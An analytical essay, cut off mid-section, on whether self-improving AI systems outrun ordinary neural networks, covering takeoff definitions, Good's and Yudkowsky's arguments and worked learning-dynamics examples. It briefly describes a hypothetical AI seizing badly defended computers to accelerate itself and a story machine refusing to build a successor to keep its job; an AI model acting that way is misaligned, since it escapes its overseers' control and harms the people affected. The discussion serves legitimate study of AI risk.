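# Do self-improving AI systems improve faster than ordinary neural networks? The intuition and its role in arguments about fast takeoff

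## What do "takeoff" and "self-improvement" mean?

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect that period to last only days or months, and one of their usual reasons is that an AI could improve itself. Suppose two programs that write software start out equally good. One can replace clumsy routines in its own source code with better ones. The other is a neural network that people train on millions of examples, using a procedure the network cannot alter. The first program seems bound to pull ahead, because each rewrite makes it a better programmer and so the next rewrite should be better too, while the network gets only what its training procedure can deliver.

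Lermen holds a careful version of this view in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. Lermen thinks that an AI that understood its own workings and edited them directly would very probably bring a fast takeoff, and that AI systems that do AI research without understanding their own internals would also speed up progress, but through slower feedback. This kind of intuition is hard to test while people use both "takeoff" and "self-improvement" to mean several different things.

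### A network with one weight

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies simple fixed functions to the sums, and repeats this through many layers to produce output numbers. Training is the search for weights that produce good outputs.

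The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w times the input. Suppose its task is to double a number, so w should be 2, but it starts at 1. For an input of 3, the network outputs 3 instead of 6. Squaring the difference, a common way to measure error, gives 9.

*Gradient descent*, the usual training method, calculates how the error would change if the weight moved slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Here the slope of the error is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. The minus sign means raising w lowers the error. The method multiplies the slope by a small step size, such as 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight: 1 − 0.01 × (−18) = 1.18. The network now outputs 3.54, and the error has dropped from 9 to about 6.05. A second step brings w to about 1.33 and a third to about 1.45, each closing 18% of the remaining distance to 2. A large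 network is trained the same way, with billions of weights adjusted at once.

The *learning rule* is the procedure that determines how the weights change, such as multiplying the slope by 0.01 and subtracting the result. A person chose it, and it stays the same throughout training. An *ordinary neural network* is one that people train with a learning rule that the network does not rewrite.

Changing the learning rule can speed up learning. With a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the first step takes w from 1 to 1.9 and the error from 9 to 0.09. But with a step size of 0.12, the first step overshoots to 3.16, the error rises to about 12.1, and every further step increases it. A system that could edit its own learning rule could make either change.

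*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, expresses the difference using φ for the process that produces improvements. Under a fixed process, the learner changes but φ stays the same from one step to the next. Improvement becomes recursive when the learner's activity revises φ and the revised φ then governs later learning. In the one-weight network, φ includes the step size but not the weight w.

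### How fast is a fast takeoff?

A *fast takeoff* lasts days to months, and a *slow takeoff* lasts years or longer. This convention is useful, but well-known authors use different cutoffs, and one of them defines the terms by something other than duration.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the clock time it takes to get from a machine of human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff, which is slow by the convention above, is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition.

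Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018, which is quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a catalogue of related terms since 1965. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

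Growth has rarely been abrupt enough to fail a test of this kind. For *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for any period in which the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many years. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. The older one roughly coincides with the start of farming, and the records for it are sparse.

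A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can replace human labour perfectly. Total output is therefore human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table below shows how output grows in this model if human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
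|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and only after that does it double within one year. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff. Yet in five years AI has gone from about 1% of human output to almost three times human output. The label is also fragile: if AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the same model would give a fast takeoff. (The reply goes on to list complications in both directions. New computers take time to build, for example, which slows things down, while AI systems might work on AI research in far greater proportion than people do, which speeds them up.)

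Tom Davidson's forecasting model gives a similar result. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises its forecast: AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. People had called this "slow", a name Davidson considers wrong.

People often say "slow" takeoff when they mean "smooth" takeoff, which causes some of the confusion. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes speed from continuity, since progress can be very quick and still follow a predictable curve, or take years and include sudden jumps. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI already contributes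 to AI development at every stage, whereas a sharp takeoff suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to that work until near the end.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the definitions based on output and ability diverge if abilities rise sharply inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped popularise the idea of self-improving AI, raised this objection in a written exchange about Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that growth might well stay at 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. He argued that regulation and habit limit technology's effect on the economy. For example, designing a vaccine may take a day, but getting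 it to people takes far longer.

Yudkowsky's forecast is much easier to dispute than the point about measurement, which seems right. World output depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on how quickly AI improves, so clock time is a better measure for comparing two kinds of learning system.

### Three levels of self-improvement

*Self-improvement*, in the broad sense, is any process in which a system's own activity makes it better at its tasks. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). The "seed AI" of the title is a hypothetical program designed to understand and rewrite its own source code.

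At the level of *self-modification*, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses, for example, change how their code looks so that detection software will not recognise them, but their underlying algorithm stays the same.

In Yampolskiy's narrower use of the word, *self-improvement* is the level at which a system's performance rises but its method of improving stays the same. The standard example is a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps and recombines the best ones, and then repeats the same procedure on the results. Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns at this level, with easy gains early on and rarer, smaller ones later.

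In *recursive self-improvement*, the system also gets better at making further improvements. It could replace its original algorithm with a quite different one, more than once. One example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. In 2015 Yampolskiy called this level purely theoretical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) restated the three levels with newer examples and still concluded that no deployed system had convincingly reached the recursive one.

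In Yampolskiy's levels, rewriting code is separate from getting better, since a virus rewrites its code without gaining ability and a genetic algorithm gains ability without changing its own code. Yampolskiy does not place gradient descent on the scale, but it looks much more like the genetic algorithm than the virus, because it changes numbers to improve a score while the procedure that changes them stays fixed. What a system modifies is a poor guide to its level, because a program could rewrite thousands of lines of its code without changing how it finds improvements. A better test, from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

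That test doesn't specify who or what does the improving. In *direct self-modification*, a system inspects and changes the mechanism it is running on, like the self-editing program at the start. In *automated AI research*, AI systems do the work of human AI researchers, usually to build a successor. Both can be recursive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the oldest version of the argument, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, describes machines that design better machines, a feedback loop that doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code.

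The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has widened. The earliest use in Cunningham's catalogue is Yudkowsky's in 2007, which refers to a seed AI. By 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic were applying the term to a system that designs and develops its own successor. Clark elsewhere adds a "prosaic" variety, in which AI only speeds up the laboratories' work, with compounding gains. Lermen objects to this widening, with some reason, because an argument about one process may not apply to another.

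### Three claims in one intuition

The contest between the self-editing program and the trained network feels like a single thought. It contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. **Uniqueness.** Only some kinds of learning system improve themselves, and ordinary neural networks are not among them.
2. **Speed.** Systems that improve themselves improve faster than systems that do not.
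3. **Acceleration.** The improvement of a self-improving system speeds up, and does not soon level off.

Arguments for a fast takeoff depend most on the claim that improvement accelerates, which is also the easiest claim to build into a definition. Yampolskiy writes that a "truly" recursive system is theorised to escape diminishing returns. If that is part of what "recursive" means, acceleration is true by definition, and the remaining question is whether any real system fits the definition. Under a plainer definition, self-improvement is recursive if it also makes the system better at making further improvements. Such a system might not accelerate, so whether it does is an empirical question.

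In Yampolskiy's own example, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster does the same to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds no gains remain. The figures are illustrative, but the program stops improving even though it meets every condition of the intuition, including rewriting its own source code.

A feedback loop can also be real but far too weak to notice. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. Google's staff use the search engine, so they can make the next improvement slightly sooner. If searching takes up 0.5% of their working hours, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Such loops start to matter at what Bostrom calls *crossover*, the point after which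 a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. Growth equations are needed to work out how strong the feedback has to be and when it explodes or fades, because the word "recursive" doesn't specify either.

Whether a system improves itself is also separate from how fast it improves. A program that edits itself might improve by 1% a month, while engineers with more data and more chips improve a network that never edits itself by 5% a month. Self-improvement describes where the gains come from, but their rate depends on many other factors.

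The *uniqueness assumption* is the belief that only some kinds of learning system can improve themselves, and that ordinary neural networks are not among them. People rarely state it outright, but the post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* comes close. It separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI changes its own design, not just its weights, while keeping its memories and goals. The post suggests that the hard kind may be impossible with neural networks and may need a family of algorithms not yet invented. This is a restricted form of the assumption, because it rules out only direct self-modification for neural networks and accepts that they could automate AI research.

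The opening example depends on the unrestricted form. In that example, only the self-editing program is said to improve itself, and its lead is supposed to follow from that. But if a network in training also improves itself, in the broad sense that its own activity makes it better at its tasks, then both programs have the property that was supposed to give the self-editing program its lead.

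## Why would a self-improving system be expected to outrun a neural network?

The best-known early version of the argument, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), started from a neural network. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

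Good assumed that the first such machine would contain an artificial neural net, and that people would teach it much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. In the hardware he sketched, neighbouring artificial neurons would communicate through tiny radio transmitters and receivers. The accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of each connection, as weights do in a modern network, and reinforcement would improve the tuning. So Good did not make the uniqueness assumption, because the machine that sets off his explosion looks more like the trained network in the opening example than like the program that edits its own code.

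Good's argument has a gap because he didn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, the second adds 0.5, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. Every machine designs a better successor, yet none reaches 2. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink this quickly, and Good gave no reason to expect that.

### Seed AI

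Self-alteration was an afterthought for Good. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and pointed out that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Eliezer Yudkowsky made self-alteration central in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), where he proposed building a seed AI that would rewrite its own code.

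Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving system could improve quickly because a designer who understands a system can make changes that blind search cannot. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so it almost never finds two changes that would help together but do harm separately. For example, the genetic code has 64 three-letter words for 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution could in principle reassign a spare word to a new amino acid, but that would break nearly everything that relies on the old meaning unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A programmer who changes a convention can update everything that depends on it at once.

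Yudkowsky was comparing designers with evolution, and the comparison only partly applies to neural networks. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, which evolution cannot do with genes. But it takes small steps, each meant to reduce the error immediately. A system that understood its own design could plan a large change that hurts performance until every part is finished.

Yudkowsky also expected an AI to have a natural advantage at programming. In his view, people write code like a blind painter working one pixel at a time, because evolution didn't prepare them for it. An AI could have something like a sense organ for code, and might then program better than people before it matched them at anything else. The 2002 paper also lists running billions of steps a second, never getting bored and absorbing new hardware as advantages. These are real advantages over people, but an ordinary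 neural network also runs on computer chips, so they do little to explain why a seed AI should beat one.

A self-improving system might outrun a neural network because its improvements feed back into its ability to improve. Yudkowsky divides any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. Human culture is the main example. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but human brains have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In a *strongly* self-improving process, changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent, as they would in a seed AI.

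This distinction is more careful than the uniqueness assumption. An ordinary network's learning rule is a constant improver, and its weights are the content. If what the network has already learned makes further learning easier, the network counts as weakly self-improving by Yudkowsky's definition. Both the network and a seed AI would then be self-improving, but their self-improvement would differ in kind and strength.

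Yudkowsky also did not expect a seed AI to lead from the start. A weak AI could improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that its programmers supplied, and nearly all the progress would come from the programmers. He warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The outcome depended on whether each improvement would open up enough new ones to reach the next. He compared this to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping one depends on how the others stand. In 2002 he wrote that nobody knew how much intelligence a system needed for the whole row to fall.

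### Five levels and a loop

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in December 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", which appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), predict that an AI will eventually get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky calls this a "hard takeoff" and the gradual alternative a "soft takeoff". The first essay sorts the causes of any achievement into five levels. The table applies them to a person building a bridge and to an AI asked for a chess program.

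| Level | What it covers | A person building a bridge | An AI writing a chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that built the mind | Natural selection | The AI's programmers |
| Cognitive | The mind's own algorithms | Brain circuits for seeing and remembering | Algorithms for storing and searching memories |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Scientific method, mathematics | Methods for solving programming problems |
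| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works | How chess works |
| Object level | The task in hand | The bridge | The chess program |

In human history, feedback runs between the lower levels. Farming, at the object level, fed more people, which let some of them spend their lives on discovery. Their discoveries led to better methods of discovery. But none of this changed the levels in the top two rows. Someone who worked out a better way for the hippocampus to store memories could publish the idea but couldn't rebuild their own hippocampus to use it.

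Yudkowsky then supposes that someone asks a sufficiently capable AI for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. The AI tackles this as another object-level task, as it did the chess program, but X is also the algorithm it uses for its own memory. If it finds a better algorithm, X+1, it can install it and do all its later work with a better memory, including its work on the next version. The process that designs the AI's mind is now the same one it uses for everyday problem-solving, which is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that the metacognitive level has collapsed into the object level.

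The example assumes that the AI can find X inside itself, know what it is for and judge whether X+1 is better. Whether it is better is not obvious if the new algorithm stores memories faster but retrieves them less reliably. In an ordinary network, the top row holds the learning rule and the engineers who chose it, and the network's outputs don't change that rule.

Some readers answered that humanity was already improving itself, so this was nothing new. Yudkowsky replied that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code were different things, and that people had to admit this before they could argue about whether the results would be alike. His reply seems fair, and it is close to Lermen's complaint about the widening use of "recursive self-improvement". The distinction also applies in the other direction, since evidence that one kind of loop is powerful doesn't show that the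 other kind is absent or weak.

### Interest paid out and interest reinvested

Yudkowsky compares two ways of holding a bond to show how a feedback loop changes growth. One investor spends the interest each year, so the total interest received rises in a straight line. Another uses it to buy more bonds, which then pay interest too. If both start with 1 and earn 5% a year, the first investor's principal plus all interest received is 1 + 0.05t after t years. If the second reinvests continuously, the total y grows at the rate dy/dt = 0.05y, which gives y = e^(0.05t).

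| Years | Interest paid out | Interest reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 6 | 148 |

Both columns use the same bond and the same rate. The reinvested total is only about 10% ahead after ten years, but nearly 25 times as large after a hundred. Someone who watched only the first decade would have little reason to expect the later gap. This is probably the best intuitive support for the idea that a self-improving system will outrun one without the loop, even if they start out level.

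A loop has this effect only under certain conditions. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a single $10,000 bond, collects $500 a year in interest, spends it, and announces that his earning power now feeds on itself. In fact, his income has only risen to $100,500 a year. Yudkowsky tests for a strong loop by imagining that the friend finds $10,000. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income, the extra income raises it further, and the loop is strong. If he buys the same small bond every year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference.

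Yudkowsky then applied the test to computer chips. Intel's engineers use computers to design computers, but he guessed that giving them chips from ten years in the future would have cut the time it took to double the number of transistors only from about 18 months to perhaps 17. He asked for corrections from anyone at Intel. When a reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines, he said he thought clusters of them could do it. Suppose instead that the engineers are software running on the chips they make. The first doubling takes 18 months, and the engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. Physical limits would stop the process well before then, and Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, but it shows how much the pace of improvement depends on whether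 the product speeds up its makers.

These imaginary engineers work as before, only faster, and the loop runs through chip designs and factories. Yudkowsky's clearest example of a strong loop therefore involves no direct self-modification, and the same loop would exist if the engineers were ordinary neural networks. His argument requires that improvements also improve whatever produces them, and a program that rewrites itself is one way to achieve that.

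Hanson argued the other side with a historical case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools did too little to help the team build better ones. In the terms of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Engelbart had bought bonds that paid a low coupon. Both explanations fit what happened. They would give different forecasts for a small team of AIs whose tools made them much better at research, but Engelbart's team never had tools that powerful.

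### Die out or explode

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to grow more explosively than compound interest. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he argues that when the end of a long chain of causes feeds back into its start, "it should either flatline or blow up". A smooth, gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compares to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

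The essay illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 further neutrons on average, the reaction grows, and if it leads to 0.9994, the reaction dies away. After 10,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons have become about 400,000 in the first case and two or three in the second, though any single round would look almost the same in both. Similarly, an AI could stall for years if each improvement leads to slightly less than one more on average, and a slight gain in ability could then start rapid growth.

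Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement loops that stopped. An optimising compiler, like the program in Yampolskiy's example, can make its own code faster but then has nothing left to improve. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought both started with too little ability and had only a limited number of possible improvements to find.

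But he cited evolution as a reason to expect a more capable system to avoid diminishing returns. Evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to brains, with no visible sign that returns were diminishing. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times. Human brains then stayed roughly constant while producing science and technology at an exponential pace or faster. He argued that if returns held up that well without self-improvement, it would be strange for them to fall by just the amount needed for a gentle takeoff once a system could improve itself.

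This evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from one lineage, the only one whose descendants could later ask the question, and it concerns how evolution finds brains, which may have little bearing on how an AI finds improvements to AI. The bond example is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because a reinvested bond grows steadily by 5% a year for as long as the bonds keep paying, rather than dying out or exploding. He doesn't calculate how much the returns could vary before growth stopped being steady, and he says he doesn't think anyone can solve equations like these to describe a self-improving AI. The width of the keyhole therefore remains a matter of judgement, although simple growth equations can at least show which assumptions make it narrow.

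"Hard Takeoff" adds ways for an AI to get past a stall. For example, suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind, and it then takes over many badly defended computers. If 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years of work takes five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger machine. Yudkowsky notes that this event isn't especially recursive in itself. An AI of any design could benefit from it.

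He expected the real explosion when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own source code. By this account, skill at AI research matters more than access to the code. An AI with that skill could improve its own code, but it could also design a successor, as Good's machines do.

### Why neural networks seemed to be at a disadvantage

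The entry on recursive self-improvement in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing, explicitly contrasts seed AIs with neural networks. According to the entry, any sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to improve itself, but seed AIs are specifically designed to do so. Architectures designed without this goal, "such as neural networks", or large hand-coded projects such as Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, "would have a harder time self-improving".

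The wiki makes a mild form of the uniqueness assumption. It treats self-improvement as something that some designs have from the beginning and that a neural network might achieve with difficulty, and it doesn't consider whether a network in training is already improving itself. The same entry includes the other two parts of the intuition, describing each recursive step as yielding exponentially more improvements than the last and repeating the claim about the narrow keyhole. A reader could easily conclude that networks miss out on explosive growth because they are the wrong kind of system.

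Yudkowsky's 2002 paper shows where the low opinion of neural networks came from. He saw them as general-purpose tools that people could train on many problems but that lacked the interlocking parts of a mind. He used "tool-level AI" for systems whose behaviour programmers specify directly, or that learn in a single domain using preset algorithms, and he thought such systems highly overrated as a step towards anything greater. Ordinary neural networks of the time fitted this description well.

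It was also reasonable then to expect that a powerful AI would have source code worth reading. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), recall that in 2003 deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, didn't work, and nothing else worked very well either. A natural guess was that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. And if they did understand it, they could write a "simple, small, clean AI" and leave it to do the hard work of improving itself. (Soares and Bensinger add that this didn't mean coding everything by hand, or an AI that reasoned only by strict logic.)

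Under that assumption the memory example makes good sense. Algorithm X would be a named piece of code with a known purpose, perhaps a few hundred lines long, and the AI could read it, see what was slow and write a replacement. A trained network's source code is short too, but reading it reveals very little, because it mostly describes how to multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Whatever the network does to remember things is in the weights, possibly spread over billions of them, with no labels. It is easy to see that w = 2 means "double the input" in the one-weight network, but nobody can read a billion weights that way, so a network told to improve X might be unable to find it.

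A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* at the time objected that Yudkowsky seemed to think AI would be mostly "written in the code". This assumption turned out to be the weak point. The abilities of the systems that came to lead the field are mostly in their weights, and come from a training process that no one had to understand in detail. Soares and Bensinger concede that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, were slow to see how far deep learning might go. As late as January 2015, Soares put the chance that it would lead to general AI between 10% and 40%.

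This history supports only the fairly narrow claim that a network is harder to edit by reading it than a small, clean program would be. That doesn't mean the network improves more slowly, since editing its own code is only one way for a system to improve, and nobody has built the small, clean program that was supposed to be better at it.

### What was the argument for?

People who knew the argument well disagree about why it was so prominent. Soares, who joined the field in 2013 or 2014 and later led MIRI, accepts that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. But Soares and Bensinger deny that this explains most of the talk about recursive self-improvement around 2008. They say it was a response to people who thought AI could never go far beyond human ability, or that growth would carry on much as usual if it did. They consider the important conclusion to be that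 a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave people far behind, and they hold that deep learning hasn't changed this conclusion.

A reply under the essay calls this account misleading because the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) intended to build a seed AI. It cites the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

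Older documents support the reply. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposes reaching smarter-than-human intelligence through a seed AI that enhances itself until it can decide what to do next. Two years later, Yudkowsky wrote that he was pursuing general intelligence as a means to seed AI, and that he planned to try to build a mind as soon as his organisation had the money. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on seed AI still lists the Singularity Institute among the organisations pursuing one.

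The reply is right about the plan. Soares and Bensinger may well be right about the debates of 2008, since an institute can hope to build a seed AI and also use the idea to answer sceptics. But the two uses depend on different assumptions. Supporters of building a seed AI had to believe that a system designed to rewrite itself would do better than the alternatives, including neural networks. To show sceptics that AI will outpace people, it is enough that some AI can do research better than people can, and Good had already argued this for a machine containing a neural net.

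## In what sense do ordinary neural networks already improve themselves?

An ordinary neural network contributes to its own improvement, because the mistakes it makes with its current weights determine how those weights change. In the one-weight network, an output of 3 instead of 6 raised the weight by 0.18. An output of 5 would have raised it by only 0.06.

If the editing routine counts as part of a program that edits its own code, then the training procedure, gradient descent, can count as part of a network in training, and the network can be said to improve itself. Relying on outside help doesn't rule this out, because the self-editing program also relies on things outside its code, such as a processor to run it and a test of whether a rewrite helped.

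Even so, the one-weight network is a weak example of self-improvement, because people supply every correct answer and nothing the network learns helps it learn more. With a second weight, some of what the network learns does help it learn more.

### A network that speeds up its own learning

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes how learning proceeds in networks that only multiply and add. The smallest such network with two layers has two weights, a and b. It multiplies the input by a and the result by b, so its output is the input times u = ab. A single weight equal to u would give the same outputs, so the second layer doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

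Suppose the network should reproduce its input, so u should be 1, and that a and b start out equal and tiny, with a product of 0.001. For an input of 1, let the error be half the squared difference between output and target, ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The two weights stay equal, so a² and b² both equal u. The product grows at the rate a(db/dt) + b(da/dt), which is (a² + b²)(1 − ab), or:

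du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

A network with a single weight u and the same task follows du/dt = 1 − u.

Both equations contain 1 − u, the remaining error. The two-layer network has the extra factor 2u because each weight amplifies changes in the other: a change in a gets multiplied by b before it reaches the output. Training makes both weights larger, so later training has more effect. The table compares the two networks. (With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.)

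| Value of u | Speed, two layers | Speed, one layer | Time to reach it, two layers | Time to reach it, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 1.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.900 | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 5.75 | 4.60 |

An ordinary network can speed up its own learning without any change to its learning rule. The two-layer network learns 250 times as fast at u = 0.5 as it did at the start. While u is small, its growth rate is almost proportional to its current value, as with the bond whose owner reinvests the interest.

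But a system that accelerates can still be far behind one that doesn't. The one-layer network learns fastest on its first step and slows down from then on, yet the two-layer network takes five times as long to get halfway to the target. It spends most of that time getting from 0.001 to 0.1.

Which network reaches a given value of u first depends on the starting value and the target, not on whether the network accelerates. Above u = 0.5, the two-layer network learns faster than the other does at the same value of u. When both start from 0.001, it catches up at u = 0.999, after 6.91 units of time. When both start from 0.1, it reaches 0.99 first, in 3.40 units against 4.50.

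Which network learns faster also depends on the target. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compared how long one-layer and two-layer networks take to get from a tiny value ε to within ε of a target s. The one-layer network takes about ln(s/ε), and the two-layer network takes that time divided by s. The two-layer network therefore takes half as long as the one-layer network when the target is 2, and twice as long when it is ½.

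In larger networks, s measures how strong a pattern in the data is. In one of their examples, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so a two-layer network learns it first. It learns each distinction fairly abruptly after a long wait. A one-layer network learns them all at about the same time.

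A higher starting value can also come from earlier learning. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues trained a network first to reproduce images of handwritten digits and then to identify the digit in each image. It learned the second task faster than a network that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first task. Earlier learning can therefore speed up later learning across tasks as well as within one.

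Deeper networks accelerate more sharply. In the limit of very many layers, early growth is proportional to u² rather than u, and once u is large enough, "learning explodes rapidly". But more layers require smaller steps to keep training stable. Even with the best step size for each depth, the deep networks took somewhat longer to learn than a shallow one, though the delay stopped growing as layers were added.

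These are exact results about very simple networks. The curves also roughly matched how a more realistic network learned the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Still, one example of an ordinary network speeding up its own learning is enough to refute the idea that no such network can.

### Which parts of a system can change?

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists five parts of an AI system that learning might alter: the weights, the training data, the objective (the score that training tries to improve), the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), and the overall code. For each of the main meanings of "self-improvement" in AI research, the paper records which of these parts change.

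| Kind of self-improvement | Weights | Data | Objective | Architecture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, such as gradient descent | Yes | | | | |
| Training on the model's own outputs | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Self-play and self-made tasks | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Grading its own work | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Changing its own algorithm or architecture | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

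Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, count gradient descent as self-improvement. They list recursive self-improvement in a separate row and call it still theoretical. Their usage contradicts the uniqueness assumption, though two researchers' choice of words is weak evidence by itself.

The list's middle rows are more useful than its first and last. A self-editing program changes its code, while a trained network changes only its weights. But an ordinary network can also produce the examples it trains on, or grade its own answers, while the learning rule stays exactly as people wrote it. These cases are much closer to what people usually mean by a system improving itself.

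### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go without human games to copy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a loop with two parts, a neural network and a search procedure.

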